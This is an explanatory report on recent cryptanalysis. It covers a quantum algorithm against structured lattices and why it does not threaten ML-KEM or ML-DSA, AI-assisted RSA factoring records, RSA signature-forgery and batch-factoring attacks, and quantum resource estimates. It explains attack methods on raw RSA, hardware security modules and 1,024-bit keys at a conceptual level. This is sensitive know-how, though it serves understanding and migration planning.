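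This is the same as multiplying polynomials under the rule that x⁴ equals −1. When the rows have n entries and n is a power of two, mathematicians call the resulting number system a power-of-two cyclotomic ring of degree n. Module-LWE, which both standards use, fills the table with several blocks of this kind, and the number of blocks in each row is the rank, k. One can arrange 512 unknowns in any of these ways:

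| Version | Rank k | Degree n | Random numbers in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LWE | 512 | 1 | 262,144 |
| Module-LWE, as in ML-KEM-512 | 2 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Ring-LWE | 1 | 512 | 512 |

Structured blocks are also much quicker to multiply, and keys are shorter because a single multiplication hides many bits of a message. The public key of ML-KEM-512 is 800 bytes, while the smallest version of FrodoKEM, a comparable scheme that uses plain LWE, has a public key of 9,616 bytes.

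The drawback of this structure is a symmetry that the attacker knows about. Shifting and flipping turns every lattice point into another at the same distance from the origin, so an attacker who finds one short vector gets n of them. The attack on HAWK exploited a different symmetry of the same family of polynomials.

Scott Aaronson had doubted that the savings were worth it. In *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026), he recalls asking "why dance on the ledge?" when NIST chose these schemes in 2022. He would have accepted longer keys in return for a less structured problem, and says nobody ever gave him an answer that fully made sense to him. The usual answer was that the structure hadn't helped attackers so far. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the most practical attacks essentially treat a structured lattice like any other.

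### What the main algorithm does

The title of Anthropic's paper limits the main result to lattices "of small rank over power-of-two cyclotomic rings", a description that fits the lattices behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the algorithm solves certain problems on these lattices, including some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE. Which versions it solves depends partly on the size of the errors relative to the modulus.

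Ignoring less important factors, CIRG gives the running time as n^(poly(k) · log n), where poly(k) grows like some fixed power of the rank k. For a fixed rank, poly(k) is a constant and the running time is n^(O(log n)), which is quasi-polynomial.

Quasi-polynomial growth is slightly faster than polynomial growth and much slower than exponential growth. Doubling n always multiplies the work by 8 for an attack that takes n³ steps, and squares the work for one that takes 2^n steps. For an attack that takes n^(log₂ n) steps, doubling n from 1,024 to 2,048 multiplies the work by 2^21, or about two million. A slightly longer key can make an exponential attack infeasible, but designers would need to lengthen keys much more to get the same gain against a quasi-polynomial attack.

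CIRG attributes the speedup to the algebraic structure of the rings, but its assessment doesn't describe the algorithm's steps. Thoughtworks' *Anthropic's cryptography papers* (2026) adds that AI appears to have helped connect ideas from previously separate areas of mathematics.

Before the paper came out, Aaronson wrote that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE could no longer count as hard for quantum computers, and he attributed the algorithm's impracticality to bad constants. After seeing the paper, he added an update, which Tsai (2026) reproduces in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*. There he called the rank dependence the most important new information. The algorithm's cost is exponential in a power of the rank, so the effect on real encryption could depend strongly on whether someone can improve the rank dependence.

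The rank dependence also fits with Anthropic's report that it found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Shrinking the blocks to single numbers and increasing the rank to 512 gives plain LWE, and the algorithm gets worse with every step in that direction.

### Why ML-KEM and ML-DSA are not broken

An attack with a better growth rate can still take far more operations at small sizes. Suppose the best older attack takes 2^(n/2) operations, which is roughly right for ML-KEM-512, and the new one takes 2^(20 × (log₂ n)²). The 20 and every number in the last column are invented, but the pattern is real.

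| Degree n | Older attack | New attack, with the invented constant |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 | 2^1,280 |
| 1,024 | 2^512 | 2^2,000 |
| 4,096 | 2^2,048 | 2^2,880 |
| 8,192 | 2^4,096 | 2^3,380 |
| 65,536 | 2^32,768 | 2^5,120 |

The new attack becomes more efficient than the old one somewhere above n = 4,096, where both already require an impractical amount of computation. ML-KEM and ML-DSA stay in the first row because all their versions use n = 256 and reach higher security levels by adding blocks. ML-KEM-512, ML-KEM-768 and ML-KEM-1024 have ranks 2, 3 and 4.

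Adding blocks raises the new attack's exponent more than the older attack's. If the hypothetical factor of 20 grew with the cube of the rank, going from rank 2 to rank 4 would multiply the new attack's exponent by eight, from 1,280 to 10,240. The older attack's exponent only about doubles. Anthropic's discovery therefore concerns what would happen if designers scaled these schemes up in a way the standards don't.

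CIRG also estimated how many quantum operations the attack would actually need against the smallest versions, ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44. Its members first used AI models to help optimise the attack, and they made assumptions that favoured the attacker. They still found that it would need far more than 2^1000 operations. If every atom in the observable universe were a machine doing 10^18 operations a second, together they would take about 10^195 years to do 2^1000 operations.

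Press accounts differ on how many qubits the attack needs. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) gives 2^1000, and Thoughtworks gives billions of reliable qubits. CIRG's figure counts operations, and a computer can perform a huge number of operations on the same few qubits. NPR may have misread CIRG's figure as a qubit count. CIRG's figure is more reliable because its members made the estimate themselves.

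The older attacks need far less work, though still too much to be practical. Kyber's designers estimated that the best attack on what became ML-KEM-512 would take about 2^118 operations, or 2^107 with a quantum computer's help, using a cautious method that leaves out several parts of the work. The new algorithm therefore needs at least 2^880 times as much work as the attack it was supposed to improve on. In a report for CRYPTREC, Japan's programme for evaluating cryptography, the post-quantum security firm PQShield (2026) concluded that every version of ML-KEM meets its target security level under the designers' method and one other.

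Attacks that ignore the structure are also still improving in small steps. In February 2026 the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein pointed to a new paper that claimed to reduce ML-KEM's security by a few more bits. He thought that the idea, if it worked, should combine easily with a larger reduction from an October 2025 paper (Bernstein, 2026). Improvements of a few bits at a time to an attack that takes about 2^118 operations are a more immediate concern for ML-KEM-512 than an attack that takes more than 2^1000.

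### Schemes that grow by raising the degree

FN-DSA, the forthcoming standard version of Falcon, doesn't have the same protection. It keeps a small rank and moves up a security level by doubling the degree from 512 to 1,024, which favours the new algorithm. Ryan considers these degrees much too small for the attack to matter, and nothing suggests he is wrong. But CIRG's estimate covers only ML-KEM and ML-DSA, so the evidence on FN-DSA is less specific.

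Efficient versions of homomorphic encryption, which computes on encrypted data, use Ring-LWE with degrees in the thousands or tens of thousands. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic's Lattice Papers* reports that Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, listed two such schemes, BFV and CKKS, as affected. A much slower scheme, GSW, relies on plain LWE and is unaffected.

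"Affected" doesn't mean that anyone can break them. Arithmetic in these schemes wraps around at enormous numbers, so the older attacks need far fewer operations than the table above would suggest for such high degrees. Designers usually aim for a scheme that takes about 2^128 operations to break. In the invented example, the new attack would still take 2^5,120 operations at degree 65,536, so it would not help an attacker. Buterin is worried about the future. If structured lattices fail, there is no good replacement for them in this kind of computation, whereas ordinary signatures can use hash functions instead.

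### How much the Lean proofs settle

Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that Anthropic released a version of the main claims in Lean 4, the proof-checking language OpenAI used for its 3-SAT result. A machine check is valuable here because the argument is long and human reviewers in this area often miss errors.

People still have to judge whether the formal statement describes the right lattice problem. If the proof takes an earlier theorem as an assumption, Lean doesn't check whether that theorem is true. A theorem about growth as n increases gives no estimate for n = 256, so even a flawless proof couldn't show whether ML-KEM is secure. Knodel makes the general point that formally verifying a proof doesn't establish the security consequences people attach to it.

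A practical test like the one for the HAWK attack is also impossible for now. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, Ryan told the Wall Street Journal that findings like the new one are hard to verify because the machines they target don't exist yet.

Verification is important because earlier claims of fast quantum attacks on lattices have a poor record. In April 2024 Yilei Chen posted a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for some versions of LWE. Other researchers found an error within days, and he couldn't repair it. PostQuantum (2026), a site on quantum security, reported that in May 2026 Ming-Xing Luo claimed a quantum break of ML-KEM, Falcon and HAWK at all their standard sizes, using only about 1,400 error-corrected qubits and 100 million operations. Six months later CIRG's members described the best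 earlier attacks as far beyond practical reach, so they evidently didn't accept Luo's claim.

Anthropic's result has stronger initial support. It comes with machine-checked proofs, and several members of CIRG had it for two weeks before publication and treated it as a working algorithm when analysing the computing resources it needs. Nobody appears to have reported an error in the main theorem in the first days after publication. That is still a short time to check a result this technical, and CIRG called its own assessment initial.

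### Earlier attacks that used the structure

Quantum attacks on structured lattices had succeeded before, but only in simpler cases. Bernstein's *Understanding lattice risks* (cr.yp.to blog, 2026) gives the example of Craig Gentry's early homomorphic encryption system, which a quantum computer could break in polynomial time when the system uses the same kind of ring as ML-KEM.

The secret key in that system is a short element of the ring, and the public key describes all its multiples. Many longer elements have exactly the same multiples. The attack has two steps:

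1. *Find any element with the right multiples.* A quantum computer can do this quickly, but the element it finds is usually very long.
2. *Shrink it to the short one.* An ordinary computer can do this.

Numbers of the form a + b√2 show how the second step works. Suppose the quantum computer returns 31 + 22√2. Dividing it by 1 + √2 doesn't change its set of multiples, because the reciprocal of 1 + √2 is √2 − 1, which has the same form. Repeated division gives 13 + 9√2, then 5 + 4√2, 3 + √2 and −1 + 2√2. The next result, 5 − 3√2, is longer, so the attacker stops at −1 + 2√2.

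In a ring of degree 1,024, there are 511 independent numbers to divide by instead of one, too many to try every combination. Taking logarithms turns the divisions into subtractions, so the attacker has to find the nearest point in another lattice. For power-of-two cyclotomic rings, mathematicians know a convenient set of axes for that lattice, and rounding to the nearest whole coordinates is enough to find the point.

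This attack depends on the secret being unusually short. For ideal lattices (those of rank 1) without such a secret, later quantum algorithms could quickly find only vectors about 2^√n times as long as the shortest, which are far too long to decrypt anything. ML-KEM's lattices have a higher rank, so these methods don't directly apply to them. PQShield concluded in a March 2026 report that attacks exploiting the structure did no better than ordinary ones at ranks 2, 3 and 4.

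Bernstein had nevertheless been warning about these rings since 2014. He argued that designers should choose polynomials with as few symmetries as possible, and later helped design NTRU Prime, a lattice scheme that does so. In his June post, he was answering someone who had defended using ML-KEM without a second algorithm because no known attack exploited the structure at rank 2 or above "at these parameters". That statement is still true after Anthropic's paper, but it is less reassuring, because an attack that exploits the structure at any fixed rank now exists, and the only obstacle to using it at those parameters is the amount of computation it needs. The new algorithm as stated doesn't cover NTRU Prime's rings, so Bernstein's choice looks better than it did, although those lattices are structured too.

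### The dihedral coset route

A second line of quantum work tried to attack LWE itself through the dihedral coset problem. In this problem, a quantum computer receives a series of states, each combining two numbers. The numbers vary, but their difference is always the same secret number s, which the computer must find. In 2002 Regev showed that a good enough method for doing this would solve important lattice problems.

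Greg Kuperberg found a method whose exponent grows like the square root of the number of bits in s. But converting an LWE problem with n unknowns into this form produces numbers with about n² bits, according to *A quasi-polynomial time quantum algorithm for the extrapolated dihedral coset problem* (Bai, Jangir and colleagues, 2025). The square root of n² is n, so the attack is exponential in n and no better than an ordinary computer's. Bai and colleagues found a quasi-polynomial time algorithm for a variant in which each state combines more than two numbers, but this didn't beat the classical attacks on LWE either.

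Two developments in the summer of 2026 brought this route closer to ML-KEM. PostQuantum's *A Peer-Reviewed CRYPTO 2026 Paper Just Gave ML-KEM's Foundation a New Quantum Target* (2026) explains that Weiqiang Wen and Jinwei Zheng proved Module-LWE equivalent, for a quantum computer, to a structured variant of the puzzle. Their proof gives attackers a new problem to work on but doesn't solve it. Daniel Simon then claimed a polynomial-time algorithm for the original puzzle. PostQuantum treated the claim as serious but unverified, and other researchers disputed it within weeks. Specialists were therefore already looking for quantum attacks on structured lattices from several directions when Anthropic's paper appeared, but Aaronson still described the growth rate of its algorithm as much better than anyone had known or expected.

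### Slightly faster attacks on ordinary computers

CIRG also mentions a group of attacks that run on classical computers and are separate from Anthropic's result. They use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis to solve problems on structured lattices in slightly subexponential time, meaning the exponent grows a little more slowly than the lattice's dimension.

Their growth rate is therefore far worse than the quantum algorithm's, but they need no quantum computer, so a version that worked at real sizes would be an immediate danger. CIRG doesn't suggest that they threaten the standards. Anthropic said it had found no improvement in classical attacks on any mainstream lattice scheme, structured or not.

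### Three papers in favour of unstructured lattices

The other three papers got much less attention, but they may be more useful to anyone choosing a replacement for ML-KEM. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, Anthropic shows across the four papers how solving one lattice problem can help solve another, and refines estimates of how well existing techniques work. Anthropic said the other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices, and CIRG agreed that they strengthen the theory.

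A method for solving lattice problems can also benefit cryptography. A link between two problems can serve as a reduction, like Ajtai's and Regev's, and a reduction that lost less in the conversion would give a stronger security guarantee. Better estimates of the computation an attack requires also let designers choose key sizes with less guesswork.

Anthropic's failure to find better attacks on unstructured lattices is also evidence for their security, but its strength depends on how hard Anthropic tried. CIRG called the combination of stronger theory and no new attack "meaningful evidence" for the security of the mainstream unstructured schemes. It asked AI laboratories to publish what they tried, which systems withstood attack and how much effort each attempt took. Without that information, the theorems are stronger evidence than the failed search.

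### A breakthrough or a non-event?

Mert Mumtaz, who runs an infrastructure company for the cryptocurrency Solana, called the research "a complete nothingburger". The Block reported that he first said so before the papers were out and repeated it after reading the news. Aaronson called the research a huge development in cryptanalysis and expected it to also be a significant advance in quantum algorithms generally. One of the reviewers who spoke to NPR said it came as a surprise "as a theoretical matter".

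These judgements conflict less than they seem. Mumtaz was talking about whether anyone's money was at risk, and it wasn't. Even Nadim Kobeissi, an applied cryptographer who had seen a draft and thought the research very significant, said he didn't believe it affected the major cryptocurrencies as they work today. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a lattice cryptographer at MIT, told NPR that the attack matters only in a world with quantum computers larger than the Earth.

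The result is informative even though it poses no immediate danger. People chose structured lattices believing that the structure gave attackers little or no advantage. For lattices of fixed rank and growing degree, it now gives a quantum computer a large one. Anthropic still counted ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest public-key algorithms available, but had less long-term confidence in structured lattices and called the result a "limited signal" of possible weaknesses. Buterin called it "for now galactic, but nevertheless serious".

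### What an improved attack would need

CIRG considers it reasonable to expect improvements in the near future. It sees it as an open question whether they will make the schemes people use easier to break, since an attack can improve greatly at enormous sizes without improving at n = 256.

Ordinary tuning won't make the lattice algorithm match the older attacks on ML-KEM-512. The algorithm would have to improve by more than 880 bits, and it would then still need a large quantum computer. By comparison, Gidney's work on factoring cut the number of qubits needed for RSA-2048 by a factor of 20, a reduction of a little over four bits.

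A better theorem could save hundreds of bits at once, though. In the invented example, the exponent grows with the cube of the rank. If it grew in proportion to the rank instead, it would fall from 1,280 to 320 for ML-KEM-512. Also dividing the constant by three would lower it to about 107, below the exponent for older attacks on a classical computer. Nobody knows whether the actual algorithm allows either change. By early December nobody appeared to have published such an improvement, and Ryan expected experts to need weeks or months to work out what the result means for the standards.

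## How close RSA and elliptic curves are to being broken

The gap between RSA-2048 and a practical attack is easier to measure than the gap for ML-KEM, because people have run the best known attack on real RSA numbers of increasing size. In September 2026, they set two factoring records with help from AI systems, at 862 and 896 bits. Neither factorization used a new algorithm, and a 2,048-bit key is still about 34 billion times harder to factor than the 896-bit number.

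### The number field sieve

Both records used the number field sieve, which Hittmeir (2026), in *Private key sieves for improved attacks on RSA*, still calls the fastest known practical method for large numbers. It builds on an older idea that is easy to follow with the number 1,649:

1. *Collect relations.* Squaring 41 and dividing by 1,649 leaves a remainder of 32. Squaring 43 leaves 200. Both remainders break up completely into small primes, since 32 is 2^5 and 200 is 2^3 × 5^2.
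2. *Combine them into a square.* Multiplying 32 by 200 gives 6,400, which is 80². Multiplying 41 by 43 leaves a remainder of 114, so 114² and 80² leave the same remainder.
3. *Extract a factor.* This means that 1,649 divides 114² − 80², which equals 34 × 194. The largest number that divides both 34 and 1,649 is 17, and 1,649 is 17 × 97.

Most large numbers don't break up into small primes, so attackers spend most of their time on the first step. In the simple version, the remainders have about half as many digits as the key. Smaller numbers break up far more often, so the number field sieve replaces each remainder with a pair of much smaller numbers, one in a second number system, and keeps the pair if both break up. The second step is to find a set of relations whose product contains every prime an even number of times, which is a huge linear algebra problem.

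The sieve's cost for a number N is roughly

exp( (64/9)^(1/3) × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3) )

where ln is the natural logarithm. The full formula multiplies the exponent by 1 + o(1), a correction that fades as N grows. Nobody knows its exact value at real key sizes, so most estimates leave it out. For a 2,048-bit key, ln N is about 1,420 and the three factors are 1.92, 11.24 and 3.75. They multiply to 81, and e^81 is about 2^117.

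The last column of the table scales up the 896-bit job, which took about ten days.

| Key size | Cost by the formula | Compared with 896 bits | Time on the same machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 896 bits | 2^82 | 1 | 10 days |
| 1,024 bits | 2^87 | 30 times | 10 months |
| 2,048 bits | 2^117 | 2^35 times | roughly 900 million years |
| 3,072 bits | 2^139 | 2^57 times | about 4 quadrillion years |

These costs are higher than the security levels given earlier, which were 80 bits for RSA-1024 and 112 for RSA-2048. Security tables subtract a roughly constant amount to fit experience. Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, for example, puts an 862-bit key at 74 bits, while the bare formula gives 80. A constant correction has no effect on the ratio between two key sizes, and past records suggest that the formula predicts ratios well. It says that the 829-bit RSA-250 should be 2.7 times as hard as the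 795-bit RSA-240. The same team factored both, using about 1,000 core-years for the smaller number and 2,700 for the larger. (A core-year is one processor core running for a year.)

The times in the last column are too low for large keys, because the same machines couldn't hold the data. The table used in the linear algebra grows roughly with the square root of the total work. Scaled up from the 862-bit record, the table for a 2,048-bit key would take up on the order of 100 petabytes, and the machines would have to pass through it repeatedly.

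### What AI added to the two records

RSA-250 had been the factoring record since 2020. The team that factored it spread the work over tens of thousands of machines for a few months (*New record set for cryptographic challenge*, 2020). The next record was RSA-260, which has 260 digits, or 862 bits. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number on X with the words "divides RSA-260" (*Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*, Scientific American).

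Lu used CADO-NFS, an open-source version of the sieve, and moved its most demanding steps onto graphics chips (GPUs). According to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, the job took about two weeks and 4,900 GPU-days, worth about $414,000. Choosing the second number system took 643 GPU-days, collecting relations 3,813, and the linear algebra 467. The sieve produced 8.3 billion distinct relations, which Lu reduced to a table of 656 million rows.

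Cognition's AI coding agents, called Devin, helped write and speed up the GPU code, tune its settings and organise the runs. Lu says that the cost of collecting relations fell about tenfold compared with the best public software, and that the mathematics is unchanged. *Cofactorization on Graphics Processing Units*, an earlier paper, describes how an older GPU, the GTX 580, took over one part of the relation search from several ordinary processors. The agents made it practical for a small project to move far more of the sieve onto GPUs.

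Sixteen days later, Steve Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) says he did it "with Claude" and gives both primes, so anyone can check the result by multiplying them. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the computation ran on GPUs that were otherwise idle. The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* says the job took about ten days and produced no faster way to break modern encryption.

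The amount of hardware supports this. The formula makes RSA-896 about 2.6 times as hard as RSA-260, so Lu's method would need around 12,700 GPU-days. Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has "Heard This From A Few People"* (2026) reports that Weis used up to 2,048 high-end chips. Over ten days, that comes to at most about 20,000 GPU-days. The chips may have differed, but there is no sign of a hidden mathematical shortcut in these numbers.

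Two records in 16 days, after a gap of six years, suggest that AI has made this kind of engineering much easier. But part of the gap was probably due to a lack of interest, since few people want to spend $414,000 on an old challenge number.

At Lu's prices, a 1,024-bit key would cost about $32 million to factor, which many governments could afford. A 2,048-bit key would cost about $37 quadrillion, roughly 300 times the world's annual economic output. A tenfold saving like Lu's reduces the difficulty by 3.3 bits, and RSA-2048 is 35 bits harder than RSA-896, so it would take ten or eleven such savings to make RSA-2048 as easy to factor as RSA-896 is now. If the only progress were computing costs halving every two years, that would take 70 years.

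Some larger numbers have been factored, but they had special forms. LORIA's *Integer Factoring Records* lists 2^1061 − 1, a 320-digit number that volunteers factored in 2012 with a version of the sieve designed for such numbers. An RSA key is also weak if its two primes are close together. For instance, 8,051 is 90² − 7², so its factors are 90 − 7 and 90 + 7, or 83 and 97. Hittmeir's own result speeds up the best proven method for this case, but properly generated keys avoid it.

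### A faster guarantee, and what a faster method would do

On 25 November 2026, Google published a more theoretical result, a claimed proof by its Cogentic system of a better limit on how long factoring takes. Cogentic is a group of AI agents based on Gemini 4. The formula for the number field sieve's running time is an estimate, because it relies on unproved assumptions about how often numbers break into small primes. Hendrik Lenstra and Carl Pomerance published the best fully proven general-purpose method in 1992. Its running time grows faster, with ln N raised to the power 1/2 instead of 1/3.

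Cogentic's proof reduces the power to 1/3, according to Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026). Google's researchers built the system and gave it the initial prompt. According to the documentation, it then wrote the proof and a machine-checkable version without further human input. Google had not yet released the files for the machine check.

The new guarantee is useless for attacking a key. Exame gives a multiplier of 105 in the exponent of the running time, compared with 1.92 for the number field sieve. Ignoring smaller terms, factoring a 2,048-bit number would take about 2^6,400 operations, compared with 2^146 for the 1992 method and 2^117 for the sieve. The new method would be faster than the 1992 one only for keys longer than about 60 trillion bits. The paper is valuable because it shows that AI agents can work on the theory of factoring, and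 perhaps because it removes assumptions from that theory.

If somebody reduced the sieve's power from 1/3 to 1/4 and kept its multiplier, the work needed to factor RSA-2048 would fall from 2^117 to about 2^75, less than the formula gives for RSA-896. In 2013, Antoine Joux reduced the power to 1/4 for a related problem, computing discrete logarithms in number systems built from a small prime. Within months, he and three colleagues had an even faster method. Their techniques depended on structure that ordinary whole numbers lack, and nobody has carried them over to factoring. But the sieve's power of 1/3 dates from around 1990, and no theorem rules out a similar improvement.

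### Forging signatures without factoring the key

An attacker can sometimes forge RSA signatures with much less computation than factoring requires. To sign a number with raw RSA, the owner raises it to a secret power and keeps the remainder after division by the public key. With a toy key of 33 and a secret power of 7, the signature on 2 is 29 and the signature on 3 is 9. The product of those signatures is 261, which leaves a remainder of 30 after division by 33, the correct signature on 6. So an attacker who has signatures on many small primes can sign any number that can be formed by multiplying those primes.

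Few useful messages are products of small primes. In September 2026, researchers at UC San Diego and the French institute Inria showed how to get round this limit with a 2007 variant of the number field sieve. The attacker asks the key's owner for a huge number of raw signatures, does a large calculation, and can then forge signatures on any message offline. The Russian magazine Хакер reports that the attack on a 1,024-bit key ran on a university cluster for several months and used about 1,380 core-years, compared with 500,000 to 1,000,000 core-years to factor the key (Хакер's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации*, 2026).

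Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* gives the cost at four key sizes:

| Key size | Factoring | Forging, after collecting signatures |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 bits | 2^80 | 2^65 |
| 2,048 bits | 2^112 | 2^90 |
| 3,072 bits | 2^128 | 2^105 |
| 4,096 bits | 2^144 | 2^119 |

The imaginary machine described earlier would take 39 years to perform 2^90 operations. This attack on a 2,048-bit key is far closer to being practical than factoring is, but it requires a system that will apply the private key to almost any number.

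Standard signatures don't allow this because the common formats, PKCS#1 v1.5 and PSS, hash and pad the message before signing, so the attacker can't choose the number that the owner signs. The bank's certificate is therefore safe from this attack. Privacy Pass, which lets people prove that they have passed a check without revealing who they are, is more exposed because the server has to sign numbers that it can't read. An attacker would need about 2^43 tokens, or nearly nine trillion, which co-author Nadia Heninger compared to the traffic Cloudflare handles in a day. Most operators also change their keys regularly. Some hardware security modules, which store companies' private keys, offer raw RSA too, and the researchers tested their attack on Thales Luna models. A thief who gained access to such a device could keep forging signatures after losing that access.

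The researchers wrote all their code by hand, without AI or GPUs. Heninger said that using them would "almost certainly" reduce the cost further.

### Google DeepMind's two results

Google DeepMind soon reported further progress, with AI agents working alongside researchers from the same two institutions. A report on the Russian technology site iXBT, *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды*, describes two results, but nothing in it supports the headline's claim of decryption in seconds.

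The first result concerns fixed padding, where the signer adds the same known data to every message before signing. Padding normally stops the multiplication trick, because the product of two padded numbers doesn't have the right padding. The agents showed that if the attacker controls about half the block or more, forging a signature is as easy as it is against raw RSA.

iXBT reports a 1,600-fold improvement over the best known attack on 1,024-bit keys. It also says that a test run took 3.5 times less processor time and less than a thousandth of the computation needed to factor the key. These numbers are easier to reconcile if the 3.5 refers to September's attack. Dividing 1,380 core-years by 3.5 gives about 394, which is indeed less than a thousandth of 500,000. Multiplying 394 by 1,600 gives about 630,000, within the range for factoring the key. So the 1,600-fold gain probably compares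 forging with factoring, and the improvement on September's method is much smaller.

Ordinary signatures don't meet the condition. A typical one places a 256-bit hash in the block, which fills an eighth of the space with a 2,048-bit key, and the attacker can't choose the hash freely. A system would be at risk if it put the message itself into the block with a short fixed label, used a 1,024-bit key, and signed enormous numbers of messages for strangers. iXBT names no deployed system that does this and says that keys of 2,048 bits or more aren't threatened.

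The second result makes it cheaper to factor many keys of the same length. In the number field sieve, the attacker looks for pairs of numbers that both break into small primes. It is possible to choose the first number in each pair so that it doesn't depend on the key. An attacker can then find the good first numbers once, store them, and reuse them against every key. The agents' version reportedly makes each further 1,024-bit key 30 times cheaper than earlier techniques did. If that applied to the full $32 million estimated above, each further key would cost about $1 million. (Keys that share a prime by mistake are a separate problem and cost almost nothing to factor.)

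Any collection of 1,024-bit keys meets this condition. Public websites stopped using them years ago, but some email domains and older devices still use them. Batch factoring does not make attacks on 2,048-bit keys similarly practical, because dividing the $37 quadrillion cost by 30 still leaves more than $1 quadrillion per key.

### Why elliptic curves take 2^128 steps

On an elliptic curve, the private key is a number s, and the public key is the point P = sG, which is a fixed base point G added to itself s times. Finding s from P and G is the earlier problem of finding s from g^s, written in different notation.

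The best general attack adds up random combinations of G and P until two of them give the same point. Suppose a toy curve has 101 points, so that counting wraps round at 101, and the attacker finds that 7G + 3P and 24G + 10P are the same point. Rearranging gives 7P = −17G, which equals 84G because −17 wraps round to 84. Dividing by 7 gives P = 12G, so the private key is 12.

A coincidence is likely after about as many steps as the square root of the number of points on the curve, for the same reason that two people in a group of 23 are likely to share a birthday. P-256, a US standard curve that many websites use for signatures, has about 2^256 points, so the attack takes about 2^128 steps. In 1978 John Pollard found a way to run the attack with very little memory, and many machines can share the work efficiently.

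In 2009, a team in Lausanne used more than 200 PlayStation 3 consoles to break a 112-bit curve in about six months, an attack that takes around 2^56 steps. Breaking P-256 the same way would take them 2^72 times as long, or about 2 × 10^21 years. Later projects have broken larger curves, but every two bits added to the curve double the work.

Besides factoring, the number field sieve can compute discrete logarithms modulo a prime. Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues did both with the same software and hardware in *Factoring RSA-240 and computing discrete logarithms in a 240-digit prime field* (2021), and the logarithm took about three times as much work as the factoring. The sieve doesn't work on elliptic curves because their points don't break up into smaller points the way whole numbers break up into primes.

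A new attack on P-256 would need to change this in one of two ways:

- *Find a useful list of "small" points.* The attacker would need a way to write other points as sums of a few points on the list. In 2004 Igor Semaev found equations that test whether this is possible. Pierrick Gaudry and Claus Diem used such equations to beat the square-root attack on some curves whose coordinates come from number systems with extra internal structure. P-256 and X25519 use ordinary whole numbers that wrap round at a prime, and nobody knows a list that makes the equations easy to solve there.
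- *Move the problem somewhere easier.* In the early 1990s, Alfred Menezes, Tatsuaki Okamoto and Scott Vanstone converted discrete logarithms on certain curves into discrete logarithms in a number system where sieving works. On P-256, the same conversion produces numbers too long to write down.

Success with either would do much more damage than a modest improvement in factoring. If a method as good as the number field sieve worked on a 256-bit curve, the sieve's formula suggests an attack would take about 2^47 operations, which a laptop could do in less than a day. RSA keys are long because designers already allow for attacks of this kind, while elliptic-curve keys are short because nobody has found one that works on them in four decades. That is good evidence that no such attack exists, but the short keys would give little protection if one did.

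### Cheaper quantum attacks

AI could also help break both schemes indirectly, by reducing the size of the quantum computer an attacker needs. Estimates of that size have fallen quickly, mostly because of better software and error correction. Quantum hardware makes frequent errors, so error correction combines many physical qubits into each reliable one.

Craig Gidney's 2025 estimate for RSA-2048 improved on his 2019 estimate with Martin Ekerå. In March 2026, researchers at Google gave an estimate for 256-bit elliptic curves, and Oratomic, a start-up that plans to build computers from individually trapped atoms, gave one for P-256.

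| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Run time | Hardware assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | Flat grid of qubits linked to their neighbours; one error per 1,000 operations |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | under 1 million | under a week | The same |
| Google, 2026 | 256-bit curve | under 500,000 | minutes | Similar grid and error rate |
| Oratomic, 2026 | P-256 | about 26,000 | a few days | Atoms that can move, so that distant qubits can interact |

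In *Google research shows quantum computers could break RSA encryption sooner than expected*, Jacobs attributes Gidney's 20-fold reduction to better algorithms and error correction. An approximate version of the main calculation needs fewer reliable qubits, and newer methods store those qubits more densely. But the computation takes longer than in the 2019 estimate, and the machine would have to run for five days without interruption. Jacobs cites IBM's Condor, which has 1,121 qubits, as an example of the hardware available in 2025.

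Oratomic's much lower estimate relies on error-correcting codes that fit a larger number of reliable qubits into the same hardware. Those codes need connections that a flat grid doesn't provide, so its 26,000 atoms and Google's 500,000 qubits are estimates for different kinds of machine, neither of which exists. Oratomic also expected breaking RSA-2048 to take 10 to 100 times as long as breaking P-256. Shor's algorithm works on numbers as long as the key, so the short keys that make elliptic curves efficient also make them easier for a quantum computer to break.

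Researchers have begun to use AI in this work. Infosecurity Magazine reported that, in a paper of 23 November 2026, researchers had used AI-assisted optimisation to make a quantum attack on RSA-2048 more efficient. The magazine gives no qubit count, running time or hardware assumptions, and does not say whether the attack would need a smaller computer, so its report is no reason to lower Gidney's estimate.

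AI agents have also helped check that quantum attacks would work as described. In *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026), agents split the argument for RSA-2048 into parts, such as the arithmetic circuits and the recovery of the factors, and assembled a proof that a computer could check. The resource figures came from earlier papers and were reviewed separately.

Three months later, *Lean-QuantumAlg* (2026) went further by proving limits on the number of operations, time and space that complete attack programs need. The RSA-2048 program takes only the public number as input. Under a mild condition on the primes, it finds a factor with at least 99% probability from 112 measured samples. The P-256 program makes 4,714 repetitions and keeps the first answer that passes a check, which suggests that its designers prioritized a firm guarantee over speed. Nobody can yet test AI-suggested shortcuts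 in quantum circuits by running them at full size, so proofs like these could make the shortcuts much easier to trust.

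## Flaws in the code and hardware that run cryptography

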